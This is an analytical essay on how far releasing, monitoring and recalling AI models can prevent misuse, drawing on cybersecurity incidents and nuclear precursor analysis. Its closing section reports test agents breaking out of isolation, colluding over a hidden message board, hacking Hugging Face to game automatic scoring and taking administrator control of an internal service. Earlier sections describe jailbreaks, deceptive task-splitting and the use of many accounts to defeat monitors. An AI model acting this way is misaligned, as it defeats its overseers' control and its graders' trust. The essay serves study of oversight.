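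Open-weight models are the hardest to recall, because every downloaded copy keeps working. A speaker quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open model the way GPT-4o was rolled back. If 30% of the use in the example ran on downloaded copies, three people a day would still be harmed after the withdrawal, or nearly 1,100 more in the first year. The number would probably fall as people moved to newer models, and hosting companies could stop offering the old one, but people who intend harm would have the least reason to give up their copies.

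A developer can add safeguards after release to a model on its own service, but someone with a copy of the model can remove them. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which further training on a few examples removed a model's safeguards, and says this could cost as little as $200. A developer who wants to publish a model's parameters can still release it in stages, starting with a service. But publication cannot be reversed, and the earlier stages will have tested the model with safeguards that some later users will remove.

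A company cannot fully recall a model even if nobody outside the company can download it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains that taking a model offline stops people from misusing it through the public service, but someone could still steal its parameters. The same reasoning applies to open weights, which are covered in the last row of the table.

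| What the developer does | What this stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the model off its public service | New misuse through the service | Effects of earlier misuse; theft of the parameters |
| Stops employees from using the model | New misuse inside the company | Effects of earlier misuse; theft of the parameters |
| Removes an open-weight model from its download page | New downloads from that page | Use of every existing copy |

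### Harm before release

METR thinks a model could cause serious harm before its public release in three ways. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or an AI system working inside the company could pursue aims that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own parameters elsewhere. Surveillance that began at public release would start too late for any of these. METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear materials, which governments require people to secure long before anyone uses them.

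Korzekwa gave a more basic reason to distrust inspection at release. Product-safety rules prevent harm by allowing a system to be released only after it passes its tests. But advanced AI might seek influence nobody had granted it, and most versions of that argument apply just as well before release as after.

A dangerous model also still exists if its developer decides not to release it. CFG notes that a company might create such a model by accident, or deliberately to study it, and discover how dangerous it is only through its own tests. The company would then presumably keep the model private, but it could still spread through theft or by mistake. CFG gives the example of LLaMA, which spread further than Meta had intended.

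METR's essay argues that these three routes could lead to disaster, but it cites no case in which one did. By September 2026 there was at least evidence that testing can harm outsiders. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), refers to several recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets during security tests.

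OpenAI has since accepted much of the argument in practice. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model with strong hacking skills could cause harm during development as well as after release, even if no user had bad intentions. The company paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face while it tightened security. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it encrypted the saved versions of Astra and required the model to pass behavioural tests and go through a period of restricted use before more employees could use it for programming. These requirements in effect extended staged release to OpenAI's own staff.

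Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that later in the year, after another pause, OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only once it had cut off their internet access. A check before release had also led the company to hold back an update called GPT-6.1 Astra in September, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within the limits of its assigned work.

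METR thinks testing before release can prevent many harms and wants companies to continue it. It also wants them to test earlier, at least before many employees use a model, and to forecast what the next model will be able to do before they train it. It asks for better security, closer monitoring of internal use and more public information about how companies manage these risks. These measures would start surveillance when the danger begins, but they would not make it easier to learn from the first catastrophe.

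### Buying time for defenders

Supporters of staged release can accept all of these limits and still recommend it. Most harms become more frequent as more people gain access, so releasing a model to a small group first keeps them rare while the developer learns. Restricting access can also give other people time to prepare. For example, if a model can find security flaws in widely used software, defenders can use it to fix those flaws before attackers get a similar model.

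OpenAI makes this case in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak, its access programme for security professionals, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer restrictions on defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers special models for tasks such as developing attacks on software to test it. The company checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and makes them sign legal statements about what they will do.

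The release of GPT-6 Astra tested the approach on a more dangerous model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. It planned to first give the advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and then extend access through Daybreak Blue.

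The ordinary version spread much faster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that organisations in the Daybreak programme would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI therefore released the model much less cautiously than it released one of the model's abilities. The model's training to refuse and a set of automated filters were meant to keep ordinary customers from using the advanced functions. When OpenAI tried prompts designed to get round the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor. About one attempt in 12 still got past this layer, although the filters might then have caught it. A limited first stage of this kind may therefore reach people the developer did not invite.

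There is good evidence that defenders used the time. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that a specialised version of Astra found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker rated as highly severe, and that the maker had shipped fixes for many of them by early November. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency used the company's models to identify four flaws in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have published fixes. It also reports that Poland's national response team used the models to help find six flaws in a network-equipment maker's software, and confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

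These fixes remain useful after the restricted stage ends because, once installed, they work against an attacker with any model. But most of the information about the programme's benefits comes from OpenAI, which according to Fortune (2026) sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Nobody can tell from the number of flaws defenders have fixed how many remain for attackers to find, or compare this rollout with one in which everyone had full access on the first day.

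The head start lasts only until a comparable ability becomes available elsewhere, and AI models improve quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, about eleven weeks after Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports the results of an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its underlying engine. The new version of Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, and the lighter version for everyday work did so in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for the September model.

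OpenAI extended Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers, but it also gave GPT-6.2 stricter default limits on cybersecurity than Astra had in September. The company admits that the limits obstruct some legitimate research and make the new models less useful for permitted security work. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, some security researchers complain that even the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. If they are right, a restricted stage can slow defenders down as well as give them extra time. The net effect depends mainly on how far the open-weight models lag behind OpenAI's.

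### What vetted users cannot show

Astra's first testers could show whether the model helps defenders. But OpenAI selected them because they seemed unlikely to attack anyone, so their behaviour provides very little evidence about misuse by the public.

Suppose that one person in 100,000 would use an unrestricted model to attack a hospital, and that a developer first releases it to 5,000 people. Even if the developer chose them at random, the chance that the group contained an attacker would be only 5%, and vetting would make it much smaller. If the developer then opened the model to 100 million people, about 1,000 of them would be potential attackers. The developer should expect no attacks in the first stage whether the public contains 1,000 such people or none, so by Bayes' rule the absence of attacks is hardly evidence either way.

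This also weakens the claim that harm grows with exposure. If the first 1% of users are the most trustworthy, they account for much less than 1% of the eventual risk of misuse. The harm rate in the first stage then underestimates the rate in later stages, even if the developer detects every case.

Daybreak's vetted users also provide little evidence of how well the safeguards for the public would resist a determined criminal, because they do not test those safeguards. OpenAI removes its automated filters for people with Daybreak Blue access because the filters can block legitimate work. In the Daybreak Red tier, a specialised model completed 95% of the requests in a test of advanced hacking tasks, compared with 1.5% for the general model.

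Feedback from such users is also likely to be one-sided, because people doing legitimate work notice when a model wrongly refuses their requests but have much less chance to discover what it would wrongly do for someone else. Security researchers complained that an earlier specialised model, which completed 57.3% of the same requests, refused too often, and OpenAI trained the next one to refuse less. That change probably did help the researchers.

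A small stage may also miss harms that appear only when very many people use a system. Kolt worries that systems which interact with millions of people could gradually change a society's values or influence an election. A trial with a few thousand users could measure whether a chatbot changes individual opinions, but even with a random sample, it would not show what happens when a large share of voters consult the same chatbot. A developer can, however, partly fill the gap in evidence about attackers by paying people to imitate them before widening access.

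## Deliberate misuse and attackers who adapt

Testers who imitate attackers can show a developer what a determined user might get out of a model, but not how many real attackers there are, what they want, or what they will try once the developer has fixed the weaknesses the testers found. Drug regulators don't have this problem with side effects, because a drug doesn't change which organs it damages in response to what doctors test.

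### Why past attacks are a poor guide

No trial can enrol real attackers. Someone who plans to make a weapon will not volunteer, and a developer who found such a person among its testers would have to stop them rather than let them continue and record the outcome.

Unlike patients in a trial, who take what the researchers give them, attackers can also wait for a more capable model or look for one with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attempt at distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, they switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

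An attacker can also hide the connection between the model and the harm. In another of Anthropic's cases, a hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties and media, using the model only through stolen API keys. These are codes that let a customer's software use a model, so tracing the activity through them would have led to their rightful owners.

In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council explained why ordinary risk estimates fail when attackers adapt. Its *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* examined a government model that described a biological attack as a long chain of events. Experts had given each step a probability, including the terrorists' own decisions. The committee objected to treating those decisions as random events, like valve failures, because terrorists look at the defences and pick the option that suits them. The probabilities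 therefore change whenever the defences do. The committee wanted the department to represent attackers as decision-makers, and advised against using the model in its existing form.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose attackers can take either of two routes to the same harm. In the past, 80% of them took route A, which works 10% of the time, and 20% took route B, which works 8% of the time, so 9.6% of all attempts succeeded. The defender then closes route A. If the attackers' choices were fixed, the success rate would fall to 1.6%. But if everyone who would have taken route A now takes route B, it falls only to 8%. An analyst who treats the choices as fixed would credit the defence with preventing five-sixths of the harm, when it prevented only one-sixth.

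AI companies can change their defences within weeks, so figures for AI go out of date especially fast. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports an internal test in which OpenAI used automated attacks to try to extract a model's hidden reasoning. One kind of attack worked 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against the version that OpenAI presented in November. Applying the older figure to the newer version would overstate the attack's success rate by a factor of 270. The new figure may also go out of date, because attackers now have a reason to look for a method that the test did not include.

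Analysts can still make useful estimates if they redo them after each change and consider where blocked attackers would go next, which they can't learn from a count of last year's attacks.

### One attacker who keeps trying

Suppose an attacker needs one piece of help that a model is supposed to refuse, and each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting it. A tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals, but an attacker who makes 5,000 has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^5000).

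Now suppose that the provider monitors its service. The monitor has a 1% chance of noticing each attempt, and when it does, the provider closes the account. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that the monitor notices it, the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

p / (p + d − pd)

This comes to about 9%, down from near certainty without the monitor. Although the monitor misses 99 out of 100 attempts, on any given attempt the attacker is ten times as likely to lose the account as to get the answer. The average account lasts only 91 attempts.

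That calculation assumes the attacker can't open another account. If the attacker opens ten accounts, one after another, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 61%.

| Accounts the attacker can use | Success if the monitor notices 1% of attempts | Success if it notices 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 61% | 9% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If an attacker has ten times as many accounts, the monitor must be roughly ten times as sensitive to compensate. Someone who buys accounts in bulk could therefore cancel out years of improvements to the monitor. The provider may do better to make bans harder to evade, by checking identities or by linking accounts that share payment details or habits and closing them together.

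The provider also has to act quickly. If it closes each account 100 attempts after the monitor first flags it, the attacker's chance of success rises from 9% to 18% with one account, and from 61% to 86% with ten. A program that sends several requests a second makes 100 attempts in less than a minute, so reviewing alerts the next morning would be far too late.

Real attempts are not independent. If the model doesn't know the answer, 5,000 attempts will fail just as one would. But an attacker may learn from each refusal, or practise on a similar, unmonitored model and use the monitored one only for the last few requests.

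### What providers have caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

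The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

By then the group had used Claude to collect passwords, search private databases and copy out data. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. Banning the accounts couldn't bring back the stolen data. Anthropic gives no date for the start of the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate the detection delay.

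The case shows that monitoring can catch a skilled attacker who has already fooled the model. It also shows how quickly the rate of a type of attack can change. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran mostly without human intervention, so a count of such attacks in August 2025 would have been zero. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, working the same way.

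Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They think attackers were using Claude for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

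Their results also suggest that a monitor can measure the wrong thing. GTG-1002 received the highest possible score, 100, but it used only 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts used. It stood out because its software linked those techniques into an operation that Claude could run largely by itself. A monitor that counted techniques would have ranked it with much less dangerous users.

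The traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any factor is zero. Someone who has built working malware but has no known victim would therefore score zero, although that is when a provider would most like to find them. Guru and colleagues instead add the components of their score, which keeps such cases visible, but the score no longer estimates the probability that an attack will succeed.

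### Whether bans hold

Several of the 2026 cases suggest that organised groups can replace their accounts easily. In May, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing experiments that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and, within weeks, was working from new subscriptions under new identities.

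Companies that copy models do the same on a larger scale. Anthropic says that after it banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week over attempts to copy its models.

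Distillation takes millions of exchanges, so these companies need far more accounts than someone who wants a single dangerous answer. A lone attacker may lack the money and contacts to obtain many accounts. But resellers offer access to anyone who pays, and the attacker in the invented example needed only ten accounts. The lower rows of the table are probably more accurate than the first for a well-organised group.

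Someone banned by one company can also still use other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different AI models for different parts of an operation. The operator of the biology platform programmed it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Each company then sees only some of the attempts, so a pattern that would be obvious in the combined records may not stand out in any one company's.

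### Why threat reports give no detection rate

All of these cases involve attackers whom a company noticed, and nobody knows how many were missed. If Anthropic catches half of the accounts that resemble the 832, it missed about 832 others, and if it catches 1%, it missed about 82,000. Guru and colleagues could have written the same analysis in either case. The true number is even harder to estimate because they left out banned accounts for which they had too little detail.

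The September 2026 report covers even less typical cases, since Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That may mean the models' safeguards worked, or that people who misused them were better at avoiding detection.

Some operations last more than a year. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes two campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026. In one, operators in Iran used ChatGPT to edit articles and offer them to real news outlets under the names of invented journalists. Nearly 100 articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved.

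Even a complete record of what attackers typed would not reliably show how much harm they did. In the other campaign, which OpenAI traced to Russia, the operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work.

A company could estimate its detection rate by asking testers to run realistic attacks without warning the monitoring team, then counting how many the team noticed. This estimate would be much better than none, but it would cover only attacks that the testers can think of, and the attackers who matter most may think of others.

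### Models that nobody can monitor

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, nobody else can see the questions, the answers or even how often the model is used. The developer may know how many people downloaded the model, but one download could serve a single student or a company with a million customers. Firms that host open models for others can monitor their customers, but an attacker can avoid those firms.

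In the invented example, the chance of detection drops to zero and the attacker's chance of success goes back to 99.3%. It may be even higher, since the attacker can retrain the model not to refuse. The public may still have some protection because open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but this depends heavily on how far behind they are.

The lag appears to be short. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In a more recent essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced abilities and publicly available ones at "at most a few months, not years". Both estimates are for general ability, so the lag for one dangerous skill could be longer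 or shorter.

Distillation may shorten it further. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign between May and July 2026, and it also accuses several other Chinese companies of distillation, some of which publish open-weight models. It reports that in its experiments distillation could help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but the technical claim is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost any task.

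Once an open-weight model comparable to a provider's exists, the provider's records become harder to interpret. A fall in detected misuse could mean that attackers have given up or moved to a model nobody can see them using. Some already use both kinds of model. Anthropic describes a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets while running another model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not see what he or she did with it.

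### Whether the main defences belong elsewhere

If monitoring misses some attackers and doesn't cover open-weight models at all, it may be better to stop attacks at a later stage. Narayanan and Kapoor argued for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think developers will never be able to make a model that reliably refuses to help with misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on context the model usually lacks.

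Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who wants to trick a company's employee with a fraudulent email. The attacker collects public information about employees, picks a target and asks a model to write a persuasive message. Each task is also part of ordinary marketing, and only the attacker's software contains the whole plan, so the model could refuse to help the attacker only by also turning away many honest customers. Giving the model much more information about its users might improve its judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it would also create new opportunities to steal that information.

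They conclude that the main defences should be placed where an attacker tries to use the model's output. For fraudulent email, that means filters, safer browsers and staff training. They still support training models to refuse harmful requests, which they think discourages casual attackers.

Providers' findings support the premise. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of the activity OpenAI investigates consists of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text or modifying code. The small, innocent-looking tasks in the GTG-1002 case also fit the argument closely.

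However, a model has access to only one conversation, or part of one, while its provider can see weeks of activity, payment details and connections between accounts. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 from a sustained pattern of activity, after the group had deceived the model with a false story. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against relying on refusals than against monitoring.

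**Cyberattacks.** Downstream defences have a clear advantage here, because software fixes also protect against attackers who use open-weight models. GTG-1002 relied mainly on publicly available hacking tools, which defenders can study too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs that find software flaws on a scale no human can match have been freely available for years. Defenders adopted them and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that such changes are painless. Teenagers could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and the two expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk now.

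But attackers adapt to downstream defences too. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer did. In another case, criminals went from one stolen access code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A school that installs security updates once a month can't respond that quickly.

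Monitoring by the provider can therefore reveal patterns across targets that downstream defences miss. Each of GTG-1002's targets could see at most an attack on itself, while Anthropic could see that one group was attacking about 30 organisations. It could warn some of them and give technical details to others. For most cyberattacks, targets should rely mainly on their own defences, with providers supplying early warnings. Some attacks will still succeed. Most victims can recover, and other organisations can learn from what happened, but this is much less true of an attack that disables a power grid in winter.

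**Biological attacks.** Here the downstream argument rests on physical obstacles. An attacker has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. They don't need to know whether the customer used AI, so screening applies equally to people who use open-weight models. (How much a model helps someone with the practical work is a question for experiments.)

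Screening has the same weakness as a ban, because a customer whom one company refuses can try another. If each company catches 90% of dangerous orders and their mistakes are independent, an attacker who can approach ten companies has a 65% chance that at least one will accept. If the first refusal leads to a police investigation, the chance stays close to 10%. A company that does no screening could make everyone else's efforts useless against an attacker who knows about that company, just as a single unprotected model could.

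It would also do little to stop a laboratory that already has the pathogen. Anthropic's five biology cases mostly involved working scientists with institutional or state support. One research group probably had samples of a dangerous bird flu virus, and another applicant described access to high-containment facilities. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and the same research could help with vaccines. Even investigators who read thousands of messages couldn't be sure what the work was for, which is the hardest form of Narayanan and Kapoor's problem of missing context.

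Anthropic accepts that no filter can allow all the beneficial research in fields such as biology while blocking the harmful research. It therefore wants to offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked, and to keep enough records to detect misuse.

Its cases also suggest that controls on the model can do more than discourage casual attackers. Filters restricted the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these gave mostly clerical help. The blocked grant application led investigators to the platform behind it. This evidence comes from Anthropic's assessment of its own safeguards. Blocking a request also may not expose the same operator again, because the operator afterwards sent sensitive requests elsewhere.

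Biological attacks differ from cyberattacks mainly because nobody can distribute a fix for the human immune system overnight, and one missed attack could kill a very large number of people. Combining several imperfect barriers therefore makes sense. An attacker with a 9% chance of getting help from a model despite monitoring, and a 10% chance of getting the materials despite screening, would have a 0.9% chance of passing both barriers if they failed independently. The true chance would be higher, because an attacker patient enough to get round one barrier is probably better than average at getting round the other.

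Many of these barriers still need money and staff. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government's efforts so far have been underwhelming, because this kind of defence requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models, so there is little time to arrange any of that after a dangerous ability appears.

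## Whether near misses warn of catastrophe

A catastrophe may be too rare to study, but supporters of surveillance make the good point that smaller events with the same causes are often more common. An organisation that records these events, which engineers call precursors, can learn how close it is to disaster. A precursor may be a near miss that hurts nobody, or it may do some damage but stop well short of a catastrophe.

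American nuclear regulators have systematically studied precursors to accidents since 1979. AI companies had several possible precursors in 2026, when AI agents got into real organisations' computer systems, in several cases during tests.

### How nuclear regulators measure a near miss

In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how likely each event at a nuclear plant was to lead to damage to the reactor's core. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a computer model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) calls this the conditional core damage probability.

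Suppose, using invented figures, that a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power. Two diesel generators should start, but each fails to start one time in 20. If both fail, the operators have a 40% chance of not restoring power before the core overheats. The conditional probability of an accident, given the storm, is therefore 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 1 in 1,000. If one generator was already out for repair when the storm came, the probability is 0.05 × 0.4, or 1 in 50. The reactor may survive both storms without damage, but an accident is 20 times as likely in the second.

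A fault can count as a near miss even if nothing else goes wrong. If one backup generator at a nuclear plant is broken for 90 days, and the plant loses outside power about once in 50 years, there is about a 0.5% chance that the generator will be needed in that time. The fault adds roughly 1 in 10,000 to the chance of core damage.

The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if its figure is at least 1 in 1 million, and as a "significant" precursor if the figure is at least 1 in 1,000. The threshold can be higher for events that shut the reactor down, which excludes routine shutdowns.

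The most dramatic events are not always the most dangerous. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire, the reactor shut down automatically, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, puts the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, which was below the threshold for counting a shutdown at that plant as a precursor. A relief valve that was out of order for a year at another plant, South Texas Project, did count as a precursor, with a provisional estimate of 3 in a million.

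The law requires plants to report many kinds of event. They filed 165 reports in 2024, and a first screening removed 141. Analysts studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. Inspectors found a tenth at Waterford, where a generator had failed and the plant had filed no event report. The inspectors were therefore a useful check on compulsory reporting.

### From precursors to an accident rate

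Adding up the conditional probabilities gives the expected number of accidents. Five precursors a year at 1 in 1,000 each imply 0.005 accidents a year, or one every 200 years. By the rule of three, an industry that counted only accidents would need 600 years without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than this. Counting precursors gives a rough estimate after one year. A year with five precursors is consistent with a long-run average of about 1.6 to 11.7 a year, so the accident rate could be between one in 620 years and one in 86 years.

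However, this calculation assumes the conditional probability is known. If each precursor really had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming an accident, the true accident rate would be one every 20 years, and counting more precursors would not reveal the error. To show directly that the chance is no higher than 1 in 1,000, the NRC would need about 3,000 precursors without an accident. At five a year, that would again take 600 years.

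Nuclear engineers can't observe thousands of near-meltdowns, so they test a plant's parts. For example, they start a diesel generator many times and count how often it fails. They then combine these measured rates in a model of the plant. The weak point is the assumption about how failures combine. If both generators in the invented plant use the same bad batch of fuel, they may fail together one time in 100 instead of one in 400, making the storm four times as dangerous.

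Most of the estimated risk comes from a few events. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that of the 63,005 events and conditions assessed from 1969 to 2005, 262 had an estimated accident probability above one in a million, 26 above 1 in 1,000 and three above 1 in 10. Those three add at least 0.3 to the expected number of accidents, whereas the 236 events below 1 in 1,000 together add at most 0.15. Hunter finds the same pattern among the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count of near misses can therefore be very misleading, because it gives a broken valve the same weight as an event one step from a meltdown.

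Precursors also give a regulator a goal it can check. By 1999 the NRC was measuring itself against a target of no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999). It would notice within a few years if it was missing that target, but it could never check a target of one meltdown per 1,000 years in the same way.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the supply of water that carries heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open, so coolant kept escaping. The reactor was undamaged. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recounted the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. According to an editor's note to his account, it started almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania 18 months later.

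The warning was on record within 13 days of the event. According to the NRC's precursor catalogue, the valve had stuck because a relay was missing from its control circuit, and the plant's report is dated 7 October.

Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. Relief valves at its plants had stuck open nine times before the accident at Three Mile Island, and the company had not told its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning got lost inside the company. In April 1978 an engineer at another power company raised a similar concern. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on.

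Three Mile Island had its own near miss a year before the accident, when the relief valve stuck open. The plant responded by installing an indicator light in the control room. This did not deal with the danger, because the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. On 28 March 1979 the valve stuck open again, and the light added to the operators' confusion.

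In September 1978, between the two events, an independent review group had advised the NRC to analyse precursors systematically. The NRC says it set up the programme in 1979 in response.

A near miss can help prevent a catastrophe only if the two share causes, somebody recognises what the near miss means, that person reports it to someone who can act, and the response removes the cause in time. The Davis-Besse event met the first two conditions and partly met the third, but the industry failed to act on it.

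### Whether the method works for AI

Nobody appears to have validated an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, given a particular AI incident. The data are thin. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries build near-miss surveillance into their detection systems, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Most of the new reporting laws also apply only after harm has occurred.

Better data would solve only part of the problem. Engineers know a reactor's design and agree on what core damage is and on the main ways it can happen. If an AI agent escapes from a test, an analyst would have to decide which catastrophe to consider, which obstacles to it remained, and how often each obstacle fails. One careful analyst might put the chance that such an incident leads to catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, and no existing data could settle which is closer. With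 five such incidents a year, the first estimate implies a catastrophe about every 200 years, and the second implies one about every 200,000 years.

Multiplying failure rates is also less reliable for AI agents than for generators. A storm is no more likely to hit a plant because its generator is under repair, but an agent that keeps trying to complete its task may try many routes until it finds one that is still open. Its chance of getting past three barriers can then be much higher than the product of their failure rates.

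Near misses can warn of a catastrophe if they share its causes, which is more likely for accidents than for deliberate attacks. An agent that ignores the limits of a small task might also ignore the limits of a more dangerous one. But someone who plans a single release of a pathogen may make no smaller release first.

Even without the numbers, a developer could use the method by listing, after each incident, which barriers an agent got past and which held. This would at least distinguish an attempt that failed at the first barrier from one that failed at the last. It would also have made the events at OpenAI in spring 2026 look more serious than they apparently did at the time.

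### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off so the results would reflect their full ability. Agents got out onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

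OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to have no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly a way to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could pass tasks they could not solve honestly. Many of those tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

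The behaviour had begun two months earlier. On 8 May an agent in training needed files from the internet but could not reach it, and tried to break into an internal service that supplies software packages. Within a week, other agents were using the same service to leave notes for one another. By 26 May some had got onto the internet through it. Around that time a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the service as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

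On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in the hacking test, which were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. They advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. The next day staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service.

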